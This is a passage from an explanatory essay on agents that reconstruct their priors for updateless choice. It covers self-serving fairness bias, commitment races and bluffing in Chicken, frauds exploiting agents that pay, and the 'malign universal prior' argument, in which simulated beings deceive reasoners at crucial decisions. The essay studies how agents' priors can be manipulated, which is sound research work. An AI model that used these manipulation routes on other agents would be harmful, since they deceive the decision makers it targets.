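For Ann, g is 40 and d is 60, which gives 0.6. An agent that wants to refuse Omega needs a credence in tails of more than about 0.55 with the $120 prize, or 0.99 with the $10,000 prize. It can't claim either credence if it knows the coin was fair. Ann has no known chance to constrain her in this way, and she only needs to raise her odds of winning from even to a little over 3 to 2.

Even if something fixed her chance of winning at 0.5, she could still adjust r, her credence that Ben would have shared after winning. The sharing policy benefits her only if he would have shared, so it is worth 30 × r − 20, which is positive only if r is above 2/3. She can accept that the contest was even, decide that r was 0.6, and still owe nothing.

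### The winner's two excuses

Ann won. Let p be the chance beforehand that she would win. The sharing policy was good for her only if p was below 0.6, and good for Ben only if p was above 0.4.

| Reconstructed p | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Who would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | +25 | −5 | Ben |
| 0.5 | +10 | +10 | Nobody |
| 0.65 | −5 | +25 | Ann |

If Ann "reconstructs" a p of 0.65, she owes Ben nothing, because she wouldn't have accepted the policy. A p of 0.35 also excuses her if she owes only what both would have agreed to, since Ben would then have refused. She can present herself as the favourite or as the underdog, whichever her history makes more plausible. To hold her to the policy on those terms, Ben needs a p between 0.4 and 0.6.

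Ann might have legitimate evidence for 0.65. For example, she may have won 50 of her 100 earlier contests with Ben but 13 of the last 20. A careful person could prefer the long record because it is larger or the short one because it is more recent. Ann's mistake, if she makes one, is to find one of these reasons more persuasive because the resulting choice benefits her.

### Experiments on self-serving judgements

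Psychologists have found this pattern where people choose between standards of fairness. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis in which participants imagined that one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours, then said what the second person should receive. On average, they thought $35.24 was fair when they imagined that they had worked the 10 hours themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined that the other person had.

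An equal hourly rate would give the second worker $35.71, and equal pay would give $25. Both rules are defensible. The average figure from the people who had worked longer was close to the amount under the rule that favoured them, and the average from the others was about halfway between the two amounts. The averages don't show which rule any individual used.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether such judgements depend on when people learn which side they are on. In each pair of students, one played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the car driver being sued. Both read the same material from a real Texas case. They wrote down the settlement they thought was fair and guessed what a Texas judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000.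 Then they had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Each five-minute round without agreement cost them $5,000 of the experiment's money in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Some students learned their role before reading the case. The others learned theirs only after reading it and writing down both judgements. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that the bias was larger in pairs who knew their roles from the start. These pairs more often failed to settle, and settling took longer. Afterwards, the students rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side, and their roles affected these ratings too.

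The students' opponents never saw their judgements, so the students had no bargaining reason to distort them, and the bonus gave them a reason to guess the award accurately. The selection was therefore probably sincere. Ann could also arrive at 0.65 honestly, just by finding the evidence for it a little more convincing than she would have if she had lost.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Learning one's role first again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was much smaller. They regard the replication as successful, although their own Bayesian analysis moved most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. The direction of the original result is more reliable than its size. In their data, the whole effect of knowing one's role came from weighing the legal arguments in one's own favour.

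More information may make the problem worse. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports on simulated wage negotiations in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Negotiators with more biased ideas of a fair outcome had longer strikes, and background information about the dispute increased the bias. A long history similarly gives Ann more to choose from.

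Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also review a field study in which researchers asked representatives of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards which groups they considered relevant comparisons, much as Ann must decide which earlier contests are comparable. The researchers found a self-serving bias in the answers and linked it to bargaining failures. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, cautions that this wasn't an experiment and that the negotiators may have answered strategically.

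### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Telling people about the bias doesn't help. In earlier work that Babcock and her co-authors summarize, informed negotiators expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Telling people to list the weaknesses of their own side worked much better. The researchers gave the accident case to 49 pairs of business students, all of whom learned their roles before reading it, and had the students in 23 of the pairs make this list.

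| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Plaintiff's guess of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Later results are less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave a similar instruction to half of 468 law students who had taken one side of an injury case. The instruction reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a court would do, but not in their judgements of what settlement would be fair. The paper also describes a study of practising lawyers in which listing weaknesses had no such benefit, perhaps because the lawyers had more invested in their real cases. In another experiment it cites, offering students 100 euros for accurately predicting a court's ruling didn't reduce the bias either.

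A prediction about a judge can eventually be checked against the announced answer, but a late adopter who reconstructs a prior without a record has no such check, so the prior is more like a judgement of fairness. Ann should still list the reasons for thinking the contest was even, but she decides when the list is long enough and how much weight to give it.

### Fixing the rule before the case is known

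Ann and Ben could agree on a method for setting p before either knows who will win. The students who judged the case before learning their roles were in a similar position. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind that experiment is that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

Both parties choose the method before they know the result, so neither can tailor it to the result, but they can tailor it to anything they already know. If Ann expects to win seven contests in ten, the sharing policy has an expected value of −10 to her per contest, so she will resist any method that leads to sharing. Her resistance isn't biased if she wants to judge policies by what she believed just before the contest. But if she also wants to set aside what she knows about her own strength, she has to choose the method before she learns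 how strong she is.

An unequal past can affect the negotiations too. In a two-stage experiment, Dezső and Loewenstein (2019) found that when a shared history had left one partner richer than the other, it could trigger self-serving beliefs about how to settle their next dispute fairly. According to Dezső (2015), losers seek compensation only from winners who won at their expense. Ann and Ben might therefore do better to adopt a rule that two strangers worked out.

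A late adopter can't fix the rule before a contest that is already over, but it can apply one rule to many past contests at once. If Ann and Ben agree to share retrospectively, each contest Ann won costs her 40 and each one she lost brings her 60. Over ten contests she breaks even with six wins, gains 100 with five and loses 100 with seven. The threshold is again 0.6, but it now applies to how often she won, which is evidence about her chances that she can't adjust. However, if Ann decides which contests to include after seeing the results, she may be tempted to leave out the ones that would commit her to sharing.

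### Keeping dated records

Ann decides what to write in a dated record at the time, but she can still choose later which entry to use. Suppose she recorded her chance of winning a contest as 0.5 a month before, 0.55 a week before, and 0.65 that morning, after she saw Ben limping. All three entries are honest, but she can excuse herself only by using the last. She needs to have decided beforehand which date to use.

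The earlier Ann may also write with an eye to how someone will use the entry. Her incentives depend on the arrangement:

- If her entry decides whether the winner shares, whoever wins, she does best to be honest. She wants the sharing policy when her credence is below 0.6 and doesn't want it when her credence is higher.
- If it decides only what she must give, and Ben will share in any case, she does best to write a high number. It costs her nothing if she loses and saves her 40 if she wins.

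Ann could also keep two private notebooks and produce the more convenient one. Giving Ben a copy of each entry as she writes it would prevent that. She could still choose a prior that favours her on questions the notebook doesn't cover.

### Asking someone who doesn't know

Ann could ask a person who hasn't heard the result, and has no interest in the land, how likely she was to win. But she chooses whom to ask, and usually does so after she has won. Suppose each adviser she might consult independently has a 20% chance of giving a figure above 0.6. If she can stop as soon as she likes an answer, her chance of finding an excuse rises quickly:

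| Advisers she is willing to consult | Chance that at least one gives a figure above 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Every adviser in this example is unbiased, so the bias comes entirely from Ann's decision about when to stop. She could remove it by naming one adviser in advance or by averaging all the answers.

Advisers who have already taken a side are less reliable. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who argues that a client should retain her firm because she can help the client succeed. Those arguments are then likely to influence her when she reports on whether the client can stay in business. Stark and Milyavsky describe a moot court study in which law students argued for a randomly assigned side and, on average, came to believe that the merits favoured it. Spamann (2024) notes that evidence from real lawyers is harder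 to interpret because they choose which side to work for.

An agent that is a computer program might have a saved copy of itself from before it learned the outcome. If so, consulting the copy is the best of the remedies. The copy has the agent's old credences and goals, so it can say which policy it would have preferred, and the agent doesn't have to reconstruct those credences. If the copy understands how its answer will be used, it has no reason to mislead, since it wants the policy that is best by its own credences.

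But the agent still decides when to consult a copy and which one to use. If it asks only after winning, a copy that knows this can infer from being asked that the agent won. To prevent this, the agent would have to ask after every contest. And if it has saved a copy every week, choosing among them is like choosing among the entries in Ann's notebook.

### Acting only where a set of priors agrees

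An agent could avoid choosing a single prior by considering every prior it finds defensible, and acting against its current preferences only if doing so is better under all of them. This works well when one side of the bet is much larger than the other. If the defensible credences in heads run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the prize is $10,000, paying Omega is the better policy under all of them. With the $120 prize, paying is better under some and worse under others, so the agent keeps its money.

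For Ann, the result depends on where the set ends:

| Defensible values of p | Verdict on sharing for Ann | What Ann does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | All favour it | Shares |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | They disagree | Keeps the land |
| 0.62 to 0.70 | All oppose it | Keeps the land |

Ann now only has to argue that 0.65 is defensible, which is much easier than arguing that it is right. If she draws up the set of priors after winning, she can excuse herself by being generous about which ones to include, and this will look like open-mindedness.

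Taken to its limit, the remedy makes updateless choice impossible. If Ann admits every prior that fits her present credences, the set includes some that gave her winning a probability near 1. Those priors always favour the policy she now prefers, so sharing can never be the best policy on every prior in the set.

Ann could reverse the default and keep the land only if every prior in the set favours keeping it. A wide set would then work against her, and she would gain by narrowing it to figures above 0.6. Whoever draws up the set after the contest can exploit either default. Ann and Ben could settle both the set and the default before the contest, but at that point they could simply agree on whether the winner will share.

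## How other parties can influence a reconstructed prior

Ben also cares which prior Ann reconstructs, because she will share the land only if she puts her chance of winning below 0.6. Anyone who knows how an agent sets its prior can try to get it to settle on one that suits them, and some ways of doing this work even if the agent makes no mistake.

### Bluffing in the game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, an opponent can change Alice's prior just by holding course, because this makes her think for the first time of crazy opponents, who hold course whatever she does. A sane opponent, who holds course only if he predicts that she would swerve, can bluff her this way. As before, she loses 10 units in a crash and 1 if she swerves while he holds course.

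Macé and colleagues distinguish three situations in which she might have to act. She might see him swerve. She might see him hold course and still believe that every opponent is sane. Or she might see him hold course and realize that he could be crazy. Alice plans to hold course in the first two situations, so her policies differ only in what she does in the third:

| What Alice does once she has thought of crazy opponents | Loss against a sane opponent | Loss against a crazy opponent | Average loss if her prior for a crazy one is p |
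|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course | 0 | 10 | 10 × p |
| Swerves | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under her revised prior, she should swerve if p is above 1/10. But a sane opponent predicts her whole policy, including what she would do in a situation she hasn't yet imagined. If he foresees that she would swerve on thinking of crazy opponents, he holds course, which makes her think of them and swerve. If he foresees that she would hold course even then, he swerves, and she never thinks of them.

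Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making the agent aware of something and the policy the agent then considers best does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have. Alice is exploitable when p is above 1/10, because she loses 1 to a sane opponent, to whom she would have lost nothing under her old policy.

Whether this makes her worse off overall depends on how many opponents really are crazy. If 1 in 100 are, she loses 0.1 per game on average by always holding course and 1 by swerving. If 1 in 5 are, she loses 2 by holding course and still 1 by swerving. So if her prior is accurate and above 1/10, she does better by swerving than by holding course, even though every sane opponent exploits her. The bluff makes her worse off overall when her prior is above 1/10 but the true proportion is below it.

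Hindsight bias can make a reconstructed prior too high, as when Alice reconstructed 0.16 instead of 0.05. A sane opponent therefore benefits twice from holding course, because doing so gives Alice the idea and makes it look more likely than it was.

### Two versions of open-mindedness

Macé and colleagues offer two versions of open-minded updatelessness. In the ex ante optimal version, described earlier, the agent always follows the best available policy according to its revised prior. In the unexploitable version, it does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

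When p is above 1/10, the ex ante optimal Alice swerves and the unexploitable Alice holds course, so Alice can't be both. Macé and colleagues say that this conflict can arise when an adversary can make the agent aware of a fact that changes its mind in the adversary's favour. The change has to hurt the agent in the worlds where the adversary does this, yet be the best choice on average over all the worlds the agent considers possible.

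Avoiding exploitation can lead to large losses. If p is 0.11, the unexploitable Alice loses 1.1 on average instead of 1, but if p is 0.9, she loses 9. She will also incur these losses in practice, because meeting a crazy opponent is one of the things that would make her think of crazy opponents, and she then drives straight into him. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version for this reason.

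That preference seems right for an agent that can trust its revised prior. But the unexploitable version has an advantage for a late adopter that can't. The unexploitable Alice holds course whatever p is, so she doesn't need to reconstruct p, and neither her own bias about p nor an opponent's bluff about it can change what she does.

### Racing to be the first to surprise the others

In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it. Kokotajlo called the general problem a commitment race. Agents that can influence each other have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully about what to commit to.

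Discussing the open-minded proposal, Kokotajlo argued that reconstructed priors would start the race again. Some agents would realize that by doing something crazy, they could make others include that possibility in their priors, perhaps with considerable weight. They would then compete to adopt whichever crazy strategies made the others give way. He accepted that a reconstructed prior might be harder to influence than a posterior, because an act the agent already considered possible leaves its prior unchanged. But he wanted someone to show how much of the problem this solves.

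The authors replied that such exploitation might not be objectionable. If Alice had known from the start that some opponents are crazy, she would have wanted to swerve, and sane opponents would have taken advantage of that too. Kokotajlo compared her to someone who gives in to threats. That person would also have wanted to give in if they had known from the start that they would be threatened, but they are still exploitable. The authors answered that they meant awareness that an opponent *might* be crazy, not certainty that he would hold course. On their view, others have an incentive to make an agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know about beforehand.

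Once Alice has set p at 0.05, it stays there however often her opponents hold course, whereas an updateful driver would grow more confident that she was facing someone crazy each time an opponent did so. Open-mindedness therefore removes one way of influencing an agent. But the reply doesn't show that the remaining ways are harmless, because an opponent can still choose which possibilities to bring to the agent's attention.

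Suppose Alice gives crazy opponents a prior of 0.15. There are also robbers, whom she would give a prior of 0.1 if she thought of them. A robber holds course at first, but he gives way to anyone who doesn't swerve and robs anyone who does. Alice loses 10 if he robs her.

| What Alice has thought of | Average loss from holding course | Average loss from swerving | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
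| Sane opponents only | 0 | 1 | Hold course |
| Sane and crazy opponents | 1.5 | 1 | Swerve |
| Sane and crazy opponents, and robbers | 1.5 | 1.9 | Hold course |

Alice would have wanted to know about both crazy opponents and robbers. A sane opponent gains by making her think only of the crazy ones, and she then follows a worse policy, judged by the prior she would have if she knew about everyone. An agent can protect itself a little by looking for other possibilities whenever someone else points one out, though it can't know when it has found enough.

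Her choice also depends on how she assigns credence to new possibilities. Under the rule that gives each outlandish kind of opponent a tenth of an ordinary one's credence, crazy opponents get 1/11, and she holds course. If somebody points out that a driver might also hold course because he has fallen asleep, the two outlandish kinds together get 1/6, and she swerves. She could prevent this by setting aside a fixed total of 1/11 for all drivers who would hold course regardless, and dividing it among the kinds as she thinks of them.

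Kokotajlo is therefore right that the race can continue, and the open-minded proposal correctly distinguishes revising a prior for new possibilities from giving in to whatever happens. How much an opponent can gain depends on the agent's method for setting priors, which the proposal does not specify.

### False claims about old coins

A swindler doesn't need to make the agent think of anything new. He can claim that he flipped a coin, that it landed tails, and that he would have paid $10,000 if it had landed heads. Suppose that on any given day, an agent meets an honest Omega with probability q and a fraud with probability r. The fraud always reports tails. The policy of paying is then worth

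q × (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100) − r × $100 = $4,950 × q − $100 × r

This is positive only if r is below 49.5 × q. Here are the results if q is 0.01:

| Daily chance of meeting a fraud | Value of paying, per day | Share of requests for money that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +$44.50 | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | +$19.50 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | −$10.50 | 0.8% |

An updateless agent that pays breaks even when 99% of the people who ask it for money are lying, because the prize on heads is so large. If the prize were $120, each meeting with an honest Omega would be worth only $10 on average, and paying would be the better policy only if more than 5/6 of requests were honest.

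The calculation changes once people know that the agent pays. Suppose its daily chance of meeting a fraud is 0.05 if it has a reputation for refusing, but 0.6 if it has a reputation for paying. Then the correct value for paying is −$10.50, although the agent would calculate +$44.50 if it used the earlier figure of 0.05. A correct calculation includes the frauds that the policy would attract. A late adopter could easily leave them out, because its memories and records come from a time when it refused such requests, and so reflect how often frauds approach someone who refuses.

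The agent could pay only some of the time. Suppose each attempt costs a fraud $20 in time and trouble, and an honest Omega gives out the $10,000 with the same probability it predicts for the agent paying. If the agent pays one request in five, chosen at random, a fraud earns an average of $20 per attempt, which only covers his costs. If this keeps the chance of meeting a fraud at 0.05, the policy is worth $8.90 a day.

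If the same person comes back every week with a new coin, the agent can also make its payments depend on his record. Suppose it initially considers him equally likely to be honest or a fraud. An honest Omega has only a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reporting tails k times in a row, so after k such reports, a policy of paying the next time has an ex ante value proportional to

$4,950 / 2ᵏ − $100

This is positive for k up to 5 and negative from 6 on. The best policy is therefore to pay the first six requests and refuse the seventh if he has never reported heads. A fraud gets $600, and he can continue only by giving the agent $10,000 or starting again under another name. Refusing is consistent with the agent's prior, because the best policy under that prior takes account of the record.

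Late adopters that reconstruct a prior are more exposed to frauds than agents that commit themselves only from now on. An agent that commits itself from Tuesday can insist on watching Wednesday's coin flip, but if it also honours commitments it would have made last year, a fraud can invent a flip from last year that the agent can't go back and watch. He can also invent the prize. If he says that he would have paid $1 billion, paying is the better policy as long as frauds are less than about 5 million times as common as honest people making the same offer. The agent can resist this only if its credence that such an offer is honest falls quickly as the prize grows.

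### Agents inside a simple hypothesis

The universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and some short programs might contain agents of their own. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such agents could deliberately influence anyone who used the prior to make decisions. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates the argument, which goes roughly like this:

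1. A short program can compute a whole universe with simple laws and then print what happens at some place in it.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings with goals may evolve there and spread.
3. These beings could discover that their laws of physics are simple. They would then realize that their universe has a good deal of weight in the universal prior, and that by controlling the places a program might print from, they could influence the predictions of people who use it.
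4. They could simulate other civilizations, find those that base important decisions on the universal prior, and print exactly what a decision maker there would observe. Their program would then fit the decision maker's evidence as well as an accurate description of the world would.
5. At the important moment, they could print something false that leads to the decision they want.

The deception in the last step doesn't make the program longer, because the beings decide on it themselves and the program needs no extra instructions for it.

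Xu estimates that the Game of Life, a very simple artificial universe, might take about 16 bytes to specify, including a starting position that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading out the results. He cautiously gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He puts the observations of a civilization that uses the prior for an important decision at a megabyte or more. Any program that reproduces those observations must be long, so a few hundred bytes to specify another universe would add relatively little to its length.

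The beings can also save bits by being selective. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, those that use a version of the prior in which the beings' own universe has a short description. He also guesses that only one decision in a thousand would be important enough. An accurate description of a decision maker's world has to pick out that decision maker from all the others, while the beings only have to search among the universes and decisions they care about. By Xu's figures, this saves them between 30 and 40 bits. Even if the saving were only ten bits, the beings would have about a thousand times the weight of an accurate description.

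An ordinary agent that used this prior might make a bad prediction at a crucial moment. For a late adopter, the influence could change the value it assigns to a policy. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) describes a civilization that simulates important decision makers and intervenes just after they decide. Suppose an agent's prior gives a weight of 2^(−20) to being in a simulation whose owners punish anyone with a policy of paying Omega, and nearly all the remaining weight to Omega's usual game. The agent will refuse to pay if the punishment is at least as bad as losing about $5.2 billion.

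Wyeth points out that this hypothesis becomes less probable as time passes and nobody intervenes, which is reassuring for an agent that learns from experience. But a late adopter that sets aside the uneventful years also restores the probability that the simulator hypothesis lost during them.

### Objections to the argument

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the beings couldn't know how to influence the prior. A program's universe exists in the computer's working memory, and the beings inside it can't tell which events make the computer print. For every program that prints a 1 when a given event happens, an equally short program prints a 0. The beings would have to guess, and might have to use a lot of resources to change their world for an effect they couldn't predict.

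Christiano replied in the comments that an accurate description of the decision maker's world has the same problem, because it must pick out the data from one particular camera or sensor, and nobody built that camera to be easy to find from outside the universe. Beings who want a program to read their message could build huge structures or vast numbers of cameras, and could try many channels at once. He concluded that they would have an overwhelming advantage over somebody who just happened to make a camera. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the beings would do no better than chance, but nobody has measured the advantage, and the beings would never find out whether their attempts worked.

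A different objection starts from the fact that no computer can calculate the universal prior. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that beings inside a program are also limited to what a computer can do, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the real universal prior. They might simulate people who use a practical substitute, but that substitute would probably favour fast programs, and a program that computes a whole universe in which someone simulates another universe is extremely slow. The beings could then influence only the universal prior, which they can't reason about well enough to use that influence.

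A commenter replied that one can manipulate a process without reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make officials trust her without recreating the whole panel to find out. So rough knowledge is sometimes enough, though nostalgebraist doubted that an approximation would work when the prior contains the beings trying to predict it.

The beings also need a reason to influence the prediction. Christiano acknowledges that if only a few civilizations would reason this way, their influence shrinks, and that if none would, the argument fails. Xu considers the possibility that civilizations with opposite goals cancel each other out. He answers that the simplest one may have most of the weight, and that several could take turns by each acting with a 1% chance. They lose little influence by acting only occasionally. In Christiano's example, beings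 with 1,000 times the weight of an accurate description control 99.9% of the prediction. If they act with probability 1/2, they still control 99.8%.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the agent could remove such beings' motive by refusing to do what they want. Another objected that an agent can't decide to ignore its own beliefs, because the beings' influence looks to it like a fact about what will happen if it acts a certain way. Both have a point, and the answer depends on how the beings would respond. If they simulate only agents they expect to influence, the simulation has no weight under a policy of ignoring them, and an updateless agent can take that into account, as it can for frauds. If they would punish the agent regardless, refusing doesn't protect it.

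Wyeth was originally sceptical of the argument but now takes it more seriously. He notes that the universal prior doesn't account for the predictions being made by a computer inside the world, and thinks an adversary might be able to exploit this mistake. To do so, the other civilization would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power and care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". That seems fair, given how many steps in the argument rest on guesses.

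### Which priors each method can reach

The argument about simulated beings may apply to more than the universal prior. A reviewer of Xu's post thinks it applies to any sufficiently capable reasoner that prefers simple explanations and treats its hypotheses as claims about its own observations. Such a reasoner has to explain why it is this particular observer, and supposing that somebody is simulating it can make that easier. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the argument doesn't depend much on the universal prior. A late adopter that merely prefers simple hypotheses might therefore be exposed too, even if it doesn't compute anything like the universal prior.

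| Type of prior | Pointing out a new possibility | Lying about an old coin | Acting inside a short program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of old credences | Doesn't change the record | Works if the record trusts such claims too much | Works only if the old credences took simulators seriously |
| An even split over the possibilities the agent knows | Works well, since each new possibility gets a full share | Works if honest claims get a large enough share | Works only if the agent has thought of simulators |
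| The universal prior | Can't work on the ideal version, which already includes every computable hypothesis | Works if honest claims have enough weight | Might work |
| An equal chance of being each person | Works only if it adds people | Gives no answer without a separate credence about the coin | Works only if simulated people count |

The universal prior and an even split have opposite weaknesses. An agent using the universal prior has already considered every computable hypothesis, so nobody can surprise it with a new one, but some of those hypotheses may contain beings who want to influence it. An agent that splits its credence evenly between a few familiar possibilities gives no weight to such beings until somebody mentions them, and may then give them as much weight as everything else it had considered. Real agents that try to approximate the universal prior may have both weaknesses,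 because they can examine only some of the short programs and somebody else may influence which ones.

Xu discusses two ways to make the universal prior harder to influence. One is to penalize slow programs, although he mentions Evan Hubinger's argument that even a fast program could be malign. The other is to choose the computer that defines the prior based on a very detailed fact about history. Outsiders would then have to simulate that history precisely to know which version of the prior they were trying to influence.

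Choosing a prior unpredictably could also stop a sane driver from planning a bluff around it, and make a fraud less sure of being paid. But Omega rewards only agents it predicts would pay, so a late adopter that makes its prior too hard for others to predict may lose the gains that led it to adopt updateless choice.
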